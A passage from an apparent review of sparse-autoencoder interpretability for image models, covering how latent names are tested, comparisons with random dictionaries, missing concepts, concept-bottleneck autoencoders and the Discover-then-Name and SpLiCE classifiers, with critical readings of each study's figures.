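Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, automated this test. The hypothesis in their title is that networks represent human-understandable concepts as directions in activation space. Their procedure has four steps:

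1. Divide each image into a grid of 16 squares and have a multimodal language model caption each square.
2. Show a language model the captions and the latent's activations for five strongly activating images, and ask for a description of what the latent detects.
3. Give the model that description and the captions for ten new images, five strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activation in every square.
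4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The test covered 27 combinations of three autoencoder types, three image encoders and three image collections. The autoencoders accounted for 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations, but the average correlation ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Even the highest average corresponds to predicting less than a fifth of the variation. Shuffling the captions in one set-up as a control reduced the correlation to about zero, so the descriptions did carry some information.

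In a small user study, people did the same task for two latents, which the language model had described as "branches" and "water". Across 14 images, the human and automated scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This gives the automated score some support, but the interval is too wide to show how closely the score follows human judgement.

These results are weak evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can come from a poor caption, an awkward grid or a weak language model. Many of their autoencoders were also barely sparse. About half the latents were active at once in the standard version and 20% in the TopK version, compared with 0.8% in the matching-pursuit version. The matching-pursuit autoencoders had average scores of 0.28 to 0.43, while the TopK averages never exceeded 0.17. The results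 do show that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a useful description.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) set a simpler prediction task with harder images. They chose pairs of images that were similar overall but differed strongly in how much they activated one latent. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra different kinds of evidence about the latent and asked which image activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time. The test covered 1,000 latents for each combination of four image collections and two encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

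The results for DINOv3 on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and on ImageNet were:

| Evidence given to the model | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text description based on top images | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus reconstructions of edited activations | 74.8% | 76.2% |

A description based on top images was therefore better than guessing but unreliable for fine distinctions between birds. Adding low-activation images helped in all eight combinations, by up to 6.9 percentage points. These images take almost no extra work to collect, since the researcher has already computed the activations.

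Summarizing the images in a sentence lost some of the evidence, and a one-word name would probably lose more. In a smaller test on 200 latents, GPT-5.6 Terra was right 72.9% of the time when given all the images, but 67.1% when given only a sentence written from them.

### Editing images and editing latents

The reconstructions in the last row of the table are meant to show a latent's causal effect. Gu and colleagues scale one latent up or down in the patches where it is most active and add the change to the original patch vectors. A separate network, trained to turn patch vectors back into pictures, then produces the edited image. One latent's top images suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Raising the latent made the tail whiter, which was evidence that it represented colour.

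Adding these reconstructions to the top and low-activation images improved the predictions in seven of the eight combinations, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. But in the smaller test they did not improve the written descriptions, which scored 67.3% without them and 67.1% with them. The reconstructions seem more useful to someone looking at the pictures than for producing better names.

The edits were also imprecise. Gu and colleagues passed the edited pictures back through the encoder to check whether the chosen latent had moved in the intended direction. It had in 64.4% of cases for latents in individual patches and 87.0% for latents on the class token, which they changed indirectly through groups of patch latents. They attribute the failures to limits in both the autoencoder and the network that generates the pictures.

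Their prediction test also left out latents with more than 20% of their activation on the background. That made sense for a study of bird markings and car parts, but background latents are the ones someone would want to identify in Waterbirds, and the accuracy figures may not apply to them.

Klotz and colleagues tested the opposite direction by editing photographs and watching the latents. They used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird images that differed in one attribute, such as a solid or spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with and without one type of object. They then checked whether the latents matched to an attribute switched on when the edit added it and off when the edit removed it. The score for the bird images is

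$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the share of pairs in which the matched latents switched on, minus the share in which they switched off. Suppose the latents for the added attributes switch on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, while those for the removed attributes switch on in 5% and off in 30%. The score is then $0.35 - (-0.25) = 0.60$.

Trained autoencoders had positive scores, and an untrained one scored close to zero. This is good evidence that some matches reflect the attribute rather than accidents of the labelled images. But autoencoders that agreed better with the labels did not always respond better to edits. For TopK autoencoders on CLIP's bird vectors, agreement with the labels rose as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked early and then dropped sharply.

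Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes for this reason. Their advice may not apply to dictionaries trained on millions of images, such as the one Rao and colleagues built. CUB is far smaller, and some of the larger autoencoders trained on it also became worse at reconstruction, which suggests overfitting.

Latents matched to attributes that the edit should not have changed also changed state in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but a false response in about one case in five is substantial for someone who plans to rely on one name. Some of these changes may come from imperfect edits. They estimate that up to about 10% of the retained bird pairs they had not checked by hand contain an editing error.

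### Comparisons with random dictionaries

In a large dictionary, some latents will match a concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that even an untrained autoencoder matched the human labels better as they gave it more latents. A matching score is therefore hard to interpret without a random baseline.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built demanding baselines by training autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values. One version has fixed random dictionary vectors, and another has fixed random encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent is active. In a "soft-frozen" version, each dictionary vector can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

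Their main results concern language models. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters, they found:

| | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen dictionary | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random dictionary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

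The concept test used topics such as sentiment and programming language, with 0.50 expected by chance. The editing score is higher when an edit changes one fact about a subject and leaves others alone. Descriptions of latents also predicted their activity almost equally well, with an accuracy of 0.90 for the trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem when the language model itself is random.

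Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders. In their language-model experiments, the trained version did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the concept test and 20 of 30 on editing. The soft-frozen dictionary is also far from random, because a vector of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in a direction set by training. Still, the differences are small, so a high score on these tests is poor evidence that training found the model's own concepts.

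Another test used artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, so the dictionary could be checked against them. When some directions were much more common than others, all four autoencoder types explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones. Full recovery was not a realistic expectation, since the rarest directions appeared only about three times in a million examples, but the result is a reason to be cautious about names for rare visual concepts.

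For image models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random latents only by eye, looking at images that activated them in four layers of CLIP. Some trained latents in two of the layers showed clearer concepts, while many in the other two were ambiguous. They gave no scores, so we can't conclude from this comparison that random dictionaries do as well as trained ones on images.

The annotation tests by Klotz and colleagues are stronger evidence about image models. On both CUB and COCO, trained autoencoders clearly beat an untrained one at matching labels and responding to edits. But a wholly untrained autoencoder is much easier to beat than a soft-frozen one, so the two sets of results are compatible, and partly frozen baselines could still be competitive on images.

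Klotz and colleagues also found that a popular measure of interpretability, the image-similarity score from Pach and colleagues, hardly changed when they replaced trained latents with random ones. However, Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over a whole dictionary, which is not its intended use. Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between this score and their own prediction test. Neither score can replace checking a particular name.

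### What to check before relying on a name

Participants in the naming study by Rao and colleagues generally found the latents coherent, and *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that the top images for latents trained on CUB shared meaningful visual concepts. Trained latents also respond to deliberate changes in an image. But most of the evidence for individual names comes from strongly activating images, so it is little help in judging whether a latent activates whenever its named concept is present, or whether the name still fits when the latent activates weakly.

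The use of a name determines which kind of error matters most. Precision matters most to someone reading the name as a reason for a decision. Recall matters most to someone trying to remove a cue, because a latent that misses most cases leaves the cue available through other latents. Anyone who changes the latent also needs evidence about its causal effect. Before relying on a name, a practitioner should:

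1. Label about 100 active images, drawn from the full range of activation strengths, without seeing the activations. If 80 of them show the concept, precision is 80%, give or take about 8 points.
2. Collect about 100 images of the concept without using the latent to find them, and count how many activate it. This measures recall.
3. Test images that separate the concept from its usual company, such as a tennis court without a ball and a ball away from a court. Edited pairs are useful here, as long as someone inspects the edits and also checks that unrelated edits leave the latent alone.
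4. Change the latent and look at its effect on the encoder's output or the classifier's decisions, including for images without the concept.
5. Repeat the measurements on the best-matching latent from an untrained dictionary of the same size, and preferably from a soft-frozen one.

If a latent has low recall, other latents may cover the missing cases, so they are worth searching for before giving up on the concept. The checks apply only to one trained dictionary, because another training run can produce different latents. Checking all 8,192 names would be impractical, but someone who plans to edit five latents only needs to check those five names.

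## What can be done when the dictionary lacks a concept?

Someone who wants to stop a classifier from relying on water may look through thousands of latents and find none named "water". The encoder may not represent the concept, the autoencoder may have spread it over several latents, or the naming method may have missed it.

### Why a concept can be missing

A concept gets its own latent only if that lowers the training loss. Suppose a concept appears in one image in 100,000, and a latent for it would reduce the squared error on those images by 0.5. Averaged over all images, the reduction is 0.000005. A latent that reduces the error by only 0.01, but on one image in 100, reduces the average error by 20 times as much. When the number of latents is limited, training will produce the second latent rather than the first, even if the user only cares about the first.

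*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports this dependence on frequency in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million. A concept had a roughly even chance of having its own latent if its frequency in the text was about one divided by the number of latents that were ever active. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) needs about a billion active latents for an even chance. The rule may not carry over to images, but rare visual concepts compete for latents in the same way.

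A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

Some concepts can't be matched exactly by a single latent, because a latent that uses ReLU is active only on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Such a boundary would have to separate the concept from everything else. Zhang and colleagues derived conditions for when one latent, or several that must all be active, can match a concept exactly. Suppose three images lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line. No single latent can pick out the middle image, but two can if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5. No number of latents that must all be active can pick out the first and third images without the second. These results assume the weights can be chosen freely, so training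 may not find suitable latents even where they could exist.

An autoencoder trained on patch vectors also treats every patch separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* points out that shuffling an image's patches would leave the usual loss unchanged, so training doesn't favour one latent that covers a whole object over several that cover scattered pieces. The paper's method encourages neighbouring patches to share latents. On artificial data, it recovered the known concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, it produced latents that matched concepts better, though reconstruction became less accurate. The method makes latents for whole concepts more likely, but users still can't choose which concepts they get.

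Training a larger dictionary does not always help either. When Klotz and colleagues compared latents with human labels for birds, the match peaked at 512 latents for one type of autoencoder and at 256 for the Matryoshka type, then declined.

A linear probe for the concept can help locate the problem. If a probe trained on the encoder's activations fails, the encoder doesn't represent the concept in an accessible form, and another dictionary is unlikely to help. If the probe succeeds on the activations but fails on the full set of latents, the autoencoder has lost the information. If it succeeds on both but no single latent matches the concept, the concept is probably spread over several latents.

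### An audit of 65,536 latents

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues measured how many of the desired concepts a large dictionary covers. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with 65,536 latents on ImageNet activations from a late layer of a CLIP image encoder. They then used CLIP-Dissect to name each latent from its activation pattern. A concept counted as covered if at least one latent received its name.

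| Concept list | Concepts | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden, a set of basic visual concepts | 1,197 | 1,153 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM, related to ImageNet | 4,729 | 3,445 | 72.8% |
| DECIDER, related to ImageNet | 7,827 | 4,333 | 55.3% |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 1,857 | 61.9% |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 5,596 | 28.0% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder failed to capture 27% to 45% of the ImageNet-related concepts. The figures don't quite support this, because CLIP-Dissect gives each latent only its best-matching name. If "car" scores slightly higher than "automobile" for every latent that responds to cars, "automobile" counts as missing. Longer lists contain more near-synonyms, and the list of 20,000 common words also includes many that no photograph could show. CLIP-Dissect gave the same latents almost five times as many different names from that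 list as from Broden, although those names covered a far smaller share of the list.

The method can also overstate coverage. The Broden test had about 55 latents for each concept, so some matches may be due to chance. In CLIP-Dissect's own evaluation, its descriptions were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The audit is therefore good evidence that users often won't find a latent with the name they want, but weaker evidence about which concepts the dictionary lacks.

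Kulkarni and colleagues also measured steerability, which is how reliably raising a latent makes another model produce the concept the latent is named after. Starting from a blank white image, they set one latent to a high value throughout, decoded the result and passed it to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images using CLIP's activations. They asked LLaVA to name what it saw in one word and scored how close its answer was in meaning to the latent's name. Raising the latent named "bathroom" produced the answer "bathroom", and raising "chocolate syrup" produced "cookie".

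They measured interpretability by the strength of the match that CLIP-Dissect found. Only 18.8% of latents were above average on both interpretability and steerability, and 36.3% were below average on both. These shares depend on the cut-offs. When they lowered the steerability cut-off from the average to the steerability of CLIP's original neurons, 29% of latents passed on both.

Interpretability and steerability scores were only loosely related. Of the latents with above-average interpretability, 49% also had above-average steerability, compared with 41% of the others. A clear name is therefore a poor predictor of whether an edit will work. However, a wrong name can lower both scores, so some of the latents that failed may have coherent effects that a different name would describe.

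### Pruning latents and adding chosen concepts

Their remedy, the Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoder, keeps the best latents and adds new units for concepts the user has chosen:

1. Train an ordinary sparse autoencoder and score each latent on interpretability and steerability.
2. Add the two scores and delete the latents with the lowest totals. In the main experiments, about 30,000 of the 65,536 latents remained.
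3. Take the user's list of concepts and remove those that the remaining latents already cover, according to CLIP-Dissect.
4. Add one unit for each concept still missing, and train these units while the remaining latents stay fixed.

With the ImageNet-related VLG-CBM list, the last two steps added about 2,000 units. If $z$ is the encoder's activation vector and $a'$ holds the activations of the remaining latents, the new model computes

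$$c = E(z - b)$$

$$\hat{z} = W'_{\text{dec}}\,a' + D\,\mathrm{TopK}(c) + b$$

The matrix $E$ turns the activation vector into scores $c$ for the added concepts, and $D$ turns the five highest scores into a contribution to the reconstruction. The constant $b$ comes from the original autoencoder.

Training alternates between three losses. The first is the usual reconstruction error, which the added units must reduce because pruning removed part of the reconstruction. Deleting a latent that was weak on both scores increased this error about four times as much, on average, as deleting one that was strong on both.

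The interpretability loss trains $E$ so that each unit's scores follow CLIP's scores for the concept across a batch of images. CLIP provides the labels, so nobody has to annotate images. The loss compares the cubes of the scores, which gives more weight to images where the concept is strong.

The steerability loss trains $D$. It passes the reconstruction back through $E$ and compares the resulting concept scores, $\hat{c} = E(\hat{z} - b)$, with the same CLIP scores. The loss is high if $D$ represents "umbrella" in a form that $E$ does not score as one. This tests whether the added units can still detect a concept after decoding and re-encoding it, but not whether a classifier would respond to it. Adding this loss raised measured steerability by 2.9%.

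Kulkarni and colleagues tested the result on two versions of LLaVA, which produces text, and on UnCLIP, which generates images. They report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. The steerability figure seems wrong, because for one version of LLaVA they added the gains on two measures instead of averaging them. Their scores give an average steerability gain of about 12%, ranging from 2% for UnCLIP to 27.5% for the other version of LLaVA.

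The scores for that version also show where the gains came from. Steerability here is the score when one unit is active and all others are zero:

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted latents | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Remaining latents | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Remaining and added together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

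The remaining latents alone scored almost the same as the full model. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from deleting low-scoring latents, which raises the average without improving any latent. The added units had the highest interpretability, but they were trained to imitate CLIP's scores, and the evaluation also compares units with CLIP's scores. Their main benefit is giving the user a unit for each concept that had none.

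None of these tests used the concepts to classify images. The closest was a reconstruction check, where CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 74.1% with the original autoencoder and 73.8% with the new one. This shows that pruning and retraining preserved the information CLIP needs, but it doesn't show that a classifier built on the concepts would be accurate or easier to correct. Steerability may not transfer to a classifier either. Across 1,329 added concepts shared by the LLaVA and UnCLIP versions, the correlation between steerability in the two models was only 0.06.

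### Supervised concepts in image classifiers

In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested user-defined concepts on two classifiers, the small convolutional network ResNet-18 and a vision transformer that classifies images zero-shot. The tasks were to sort images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes and to predict the gender labels in CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs.

Their method needs two labels for every concept in an image. A vision-language model detects whether the concept is present, and a segmentation model marks where it is. A first module learns to predict both labels from the classifier's activations, and a second learns to rebuild the activations from those predictions. After both modules are trained, a set of unsupervised units, called free tokens, learns to rebuild the part of the activations that the second module misses. This order is meant to keep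 information about the chosen concepts out of the free tokens.

On CelebA, the facial concepts reconstructed the face better than the background. In three layers of ResNet-18, the error on the background was 1.40 to 1.47 times the error on the face. The ratio was close to 1 for an earlier method, whose labels marked whether a concept was present but not where. The location labels therefore helped tie the concepts to the face, but this comparison doesn't show that the "beard" unit responds to beards rather than to another part of the face.

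Ding and colleagues also edited concept scores to correct misclassified faces. When the classifier had labelled a man as a woman, they raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1, rebuilt the activations and let the classifier continue from there. For women labelled as men, they set the same scores to 0. This corrected many errors, especially in the deeper layers of the transformer, so the concept scores do influence the classifier. But it doesn't show that ambiguous concepts caused the errors, as they conclude, because a strong push towards male or female could reverse a decision whatever caused it. They also needed the correct label to choose the direction, so the procedure can't correct new images as it stands.

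Ding and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the labelling models can give the classifier's activations the wrong meaning. The location labels also work better for objects than for textures or abstract properties. *AlignSAE* (2025) likewise combines supervised concept units with a large set of free ones, but tests them on language models.

### Searching for latents that match a concept

If the concept is spread over several latents, a user may be able to find them without training new units. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, developed a search for an existing dictionary and tested it on SDXL-Turbo, an image generator, with 20 types of object. The search begins with generated images of each object and a segmentation model that marks where the object is. It ranks each latent by

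$$\text{score}(i) = \text{share}_i(\text{concept}) - \text{share}_i(\text{others})$$

where $\text{share}_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total activation inside the marked regions. If a latent accounts for 8% of the activation on birds and 1% on the other objects, its score is 0.07.

The search then looks for the smallest group of top-ranked latents that can separate patches inside the object from patches outside it. A linear classifier using the group must reach at least 95% of the accuracy of one that uses every latent. A group can have at most 64 latents, and if none reaches the target, the search returns the largest group it tried. Users should therefore check whether the group met the target before concluding that the search has found the concept.

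Baker tested the groups by suppressing them and generating the images again. The main score averages the share of images from which the object disappeared and the share in which other objects survived, so changing nothing would score about 0.5. The comparison was with SAeUron, an earlier method that tries many combinations of latents and edit strengths and generates images with each:

| Method | Removal score | Operations per concept |
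|---|---|---|
| ESSI, automatic strength | 0.833 | 28 trillion |
| ESSI, searched strength | 0.911 | 31,000 trillion |
| SAeUron | 0.960 | 250,000 trillion |

Baker emphasises that ESSI selects latents with about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron. The full reduction applies only with the automatic strength, which left some objects almost untouched, scoring 0.51 for birds and 0.50 for the sea. Searching over strengths raised these scores to 0.995 and 0.88, but left only about an eightfold reduction in computation. For humans the score stayed at 0.51, while SAeUron reached 0.87, so the choice of latents can matter as well as the strength.

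Another method in the comparison, *CASL* (2026), learns a map from latents to changes that add a chosen concept. It scored only about 0.5, though Baker notes that its developers designed it for a different generator and tested it on facial features.

ESSI's search needs only patch activations and marked regions, so a researcher could apply it to an image encoder. Its removal scores would not show whether a classifier still uses an object, because they measure whether a generator still draws it.

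### Discovering concepts or choosing them

A latent learned without labels gives some evidence about how the encoder organises its information, even if its name is wrong. A supervised unit shows only that the chosen concept, or something that accompanies it, can be predicted from the activations, not that the encoder represents the concept separately or that a classifier uses it.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts that users could not have specified in advance. For known concepts, they cite comparisons on language models in which simpler methods did better. Across 113 text classification tasks, for example, classifiers trained on latents did not outperform classifiers trained on the original activations. They note that results for known concepts are improving, but a linear probe is still the better first choice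 for anyone who can already name a concept and label examples of it. The encoder half of Kulkarni and colleagues' added block is itself a set of linear probes trained on labels from CLIP. The block also provides a way to write an edited score back into the activations.

A user would ask for a supervised "water" unit in a classifier trained on Waterbirds only if they already suspected that the classifier relied on water. Even then, setting that unit to zero could leave information about water in the other latents.

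## How is a classifier built from named latents, and how accurate is it?

Once researchers have trained and named a dictionary, they only need to add a linear layer to make a classifier. The classifier Rao and colleagues built this way is almost as accurate as a linear probe on the same encoder. Two other designs rely more on words. SpLiCE replaces the learned dictionary with word embeddings, and PCBM-ReD uses the latents only to suggest concepts.

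### One dictionary for many tasks

The method of Rao and colleagues, called Discover-then-Name, has four steps. The first two happen once, and the others are repeated for every new set of classes:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the CLIP embeddings of the CC3M images.
2. Freeze the autoencoder and give each latent the closest word as its name.
3. Run the labelled images of the new task through CLIP and the frozen autoencoder, and record the latent activations.
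4. Train a linear layer to predict the class from those activations.

For an image $x$, the linear layer gives class $k$ the score

$$s_k(x) = \sum_i w_{ki}\, a_i(x)$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $w_{ki}$ is a trained weight. The class with the highest score wins. If $y$ is the correct class, training makes this loss small, averaged over the labelled images:

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s_y)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)} + \lambda_2 \sum_{k,i} |w_{ki}|$$

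The first term is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The second pushes weights towards zero, so fewer latents contribute to each class.

Every task uses the same latents, but one of the test datasets influenced the choice of dictionary. Rao and colleagues trained autoencoders with various settings and, for their main encoder, kept the one whose reconstructions gave the best zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. It had the weakest sparsity penalty and the largest dictionary they tried. For the linear layer, they tried $\lambda_2$ values of 0, 0.1 and 1 and kept the most accurate result, so some of the classifiers may have had no sparsity penalty on their weights. They report that much sparser classifiers lose only a little accuracy.

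### From a class score to an explanation

The linear layer has no constant term, so a class score is exactly the sum of the latents' contributions, each an activation multiplied by a weight. Here is an invented example with four active latents and two classes:

| Latent | Activation | Weight for "junkyard" | Contribution | Weight for "car park" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corrosion | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
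| car | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| toaster | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| forest | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Total score | | | 3.8 | | 1.7 |

Rao and colleagues explain a classifier's decision by listing the concepts that contributed most to the predicted class. In one example, the classifier predicts "junkyard", and the top concepts are corrosion, car and toaster.

Such a list can mislead, because a prediction depends on how the classes compare. "Car" adds 0.6 to the junkyard score but 2.4 to the car park score, so it counts against "junkyard" when the two are compared. Adding 1 to the weight of "car" for every class would make "car" a more prominent reason for each of them without changing any prediction, since all the scores would rise equally. The sparsity penalty discourages large shifts like this, but subtracting one class's contributions from the other's is still the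 way to see why the classifier preferred one to the other.

To explain a class as a whole, Rao and colleagues average each latent's contribution over the validation images of that class. The weight is the same for every image, so the average is

$$\bar{c}_{ki} = w_{ki}\, \bar{a}_{ki}$$

where $\bar{a}_{ki}$ is the latent's average activation on images of class $k$. This ranking favours common cues. A latent that contributes 3.0 to the score in 2% of the images and nothing in the rest averages only 0.06, so it would probably not appear in the explanation, even if it decides those few cases.

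### What the explanations look like

Most of the published examples come from Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 types of scene. For each of two junkyard pictures, the top concept was "corrosion". The second was "car" for one and "tractor" for the other, which matched what each picture showed. Other explanations include concepts associated with the class, such as "alps" and "everest" for a glacier.

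Some concepts seem odd for the class they support. "Toaster" counted towards "junkyard", which Rao and colleagues attribute to the corroded surface in the picture. In an ImageNet example, "jaw" counted towards "drink pitcher", apparently because the pitchers' openings resembled jaws. The researchers found no good reason for "truth" on a brass memorial plaque or "districts" on a football field.

If they are right about the toaster, the latent detects a sensible cue, worn metal, but has an odd name, like the bridge latent named "prague". The classifier never uses the names, so the latent's contribution is correct whatever it is called. But a reader who sees only the name can't tell whether the latent is misnamed or the classifier is relying on a bad cue.

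Another problem is that the reasons given for a class often include its own name, which explains little. The explanation for "cliff" included "cliffs" as well as "rocks" and "canyon", and the one for "harbor" included "harbor". Rao and colleagues kept these words in the vocabulary because they assume that the classes are unknown when the latents get their names. Removing the words later would not help much, since the same latents would contribute under other names.

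The explanations also don't show where in the image a concept appears, because the latents come from a single embedding of the whole image. *CFM* describes this weak grounding as a limitation of such methods and uses patch vectors to address it.

Rao and colleagues judged their explanations to be about as convincing as those of two earlier bottlenecks on the same pictures. They based this on their own reading of selected examples, so it is weak evidence about the typical explanation.

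### Accuracy compared with other classifiers

Rao and colleagues compared their classifier with four methods that use concept lists made for the task. Label-free CBM, LaBo and CDM train classifiers on concepts suited to the dataset, usually ones written by a language model. DCLIP compares an image with written descriptions of each class and needs no training on labelled images. The tests used ImageNet, Places365, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes. With a base-size vision transformer as CLIP's image encoder, the accuracies (in %) were:

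| Classifier | Concepts made for the task? | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | No concepts | 80.2 | 55.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | No concepts | 68.6 | 41.2 | 91.6 | 68.7 |
| Label-free CBM | Yes | 75.4 | 50.6 | 94.6 | 77.4 |
| LaBo | Yes | 78.9 | – | 95.7 | 81.2 |
| CDM | Yes | 79.3 | 52.6 | 95.3 | 80.5 |
| DCLIP | Yes | 68.0 | 40.3 | – | – |
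| Discover-then-Name | No | 79.5 | 55.1 | 96.0 | 82.1 |

Discover-then-Name was the most accurate bottleneck on all four datasets and at most one percentage point below the linear probe. When two other CLIP encoders are included, it was the most accurate bottleneck in 8 of 12 comparisons, and LaBo or CDM was the most accurate in the rest. Discover-then-Name's largest shortfall against the linear probe was 2.8 points, on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-50 encoder (67.5% against 70.3%). Choosing a separate autoencoder for that dataset raised accuracy to 69.2%, so part of the shortfall came from using one dictionary for all datasets.

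Many of the baseline figures come from the original publications, so differences of a few tenths of a point may reflect differences in training. The gains over zero-shot CLIP, 11 points on ImageNet and 14 on Places365, are far too large to explain that way. Much of the improvement comes from training on labelled images, since the linear probe gains about as much.

The largest advantage over earlier bottlenecks was on Places365. Rao and colleagues suggest this is because scenes contain many everyday objects, which are well represented in CC3M. If so, the method should do worse on classes that differ in fine details, and there is some evidence for this. *Concepts from Representations* reports that, with the ResNet-50 encoder, Discover-then-Name reached 68.4% on the bird species in CUB, compared with 72.1% for a linear probe.

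High accuracy is also limited evidence that the latents represent recognisable concepts. Even a dictionary with no such concepts might support an accurate classifier if it preserved most of the embedding. The layer on the latents also has more weights than a linear probe. With the ResNet-50 encoder and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a probe on the 1,024-number embedding has about 1 million weights, while the layer on 8,192 latents has about 8 million. The comparison does not include a random dictionary of the same size, which would show how much of the accuracy depends on learning the dictionary.

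A general dictionary also contains many latents that a given task doesn't need. A follow-up paper, *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), selects latents for each task. It first trains an opaque classifier, then adds latents one at a time, choosing those that best account for the part of the classifier's output not yet explained by the latents already selected. On six image datasets, the resulting bottlenecks matched the opaque classifier, beat it or came within two points of it. But because the latents are chosen to reproduce the opaque classifier's output, the bottleneck will tend to rely on any spurious cue that classifier uses. Stammer and colleagues argue that the cue would be easier to notice among fewer concepts.

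### SpLiCE: words as the dictionary

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses a dictionary that needs no training. It consists of the CLIP text embeddings of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in web captions, excluding near-duplicates, so each entry already has a name.

Like Zaigrajew and colleagues, they first subtract the average embedding from the images and from the words, then rescale every vector to length 1. If $z$ is the resulting image vector and the columns of $C$ are the word vectors, they look for the weights $w$ that solve

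$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ \lVert Cw - z \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

This is the autoencoder's trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, but with a fixed dictionary and a separate search for each image. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "dog", "snow" and "beach", whose vectors are at right angles. If the image vector has components of 0.80, 0.58 and 0.15 along them, each weight is the component minus $\lambda$, or zero if that would be negative. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the weights are 0.55, 0.33 and 0, so the image is represented by "dog" and "snow". Real word vectors overlap, so when two words can represent the same part of the image, a larger weight on one reduces the weight on the other.

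Bhalla and colleagues mostly set $\lambda$ so that each image gets 5 to 20 words. They don't allow negative weights, since it is unclear what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean. Allowing them improved the reconstruction slightly, but the words matched human-written captions less well.

The method assumes that an image's embedding is roughly the sum of the embeddings of its parts. To test this, two pictures were placed in opposite corners of a blank image. The combined image's embedding was close to an equal mixture of the two pictures' separate embeddings, but even the best mixture had a cosine similarity of only about 0.76 with it, so the assumption is at best a fair approximation.

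After adding back the average image embedding, they used the reconstructed embeddings for zero-shot classification. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy was 66% on a set of scene photographs, compared with 67% for the original embeddings. It fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101 and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007, both sets of object photographs.

The reconstructions were poor, often no closer to the original embedding than those from a random dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing part is mostly meaningless noise. That may be partly true, but zero-shot classification favours this method because it compares captions containing class names with a reconstruction made of word embeddings, some of which may be for those same names. On ImageNet, where many classes have names that one or two common words can't express, accuracy rose considerably when the researchers added the class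 names to the vocabulary.

Bhalla and colleagues trained linear probes on SpLiCE's word weights and report scores of 0.95 to 0.97 on CIFAR-100. These scores are hard to compare with other results because they look too high for ordinary accuracy, since a linear probe on a much larger CLIP encoder gets 87.5%. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), however, describes SpLiCE as mainly a way to interpret CLIP, with no trained classifier.

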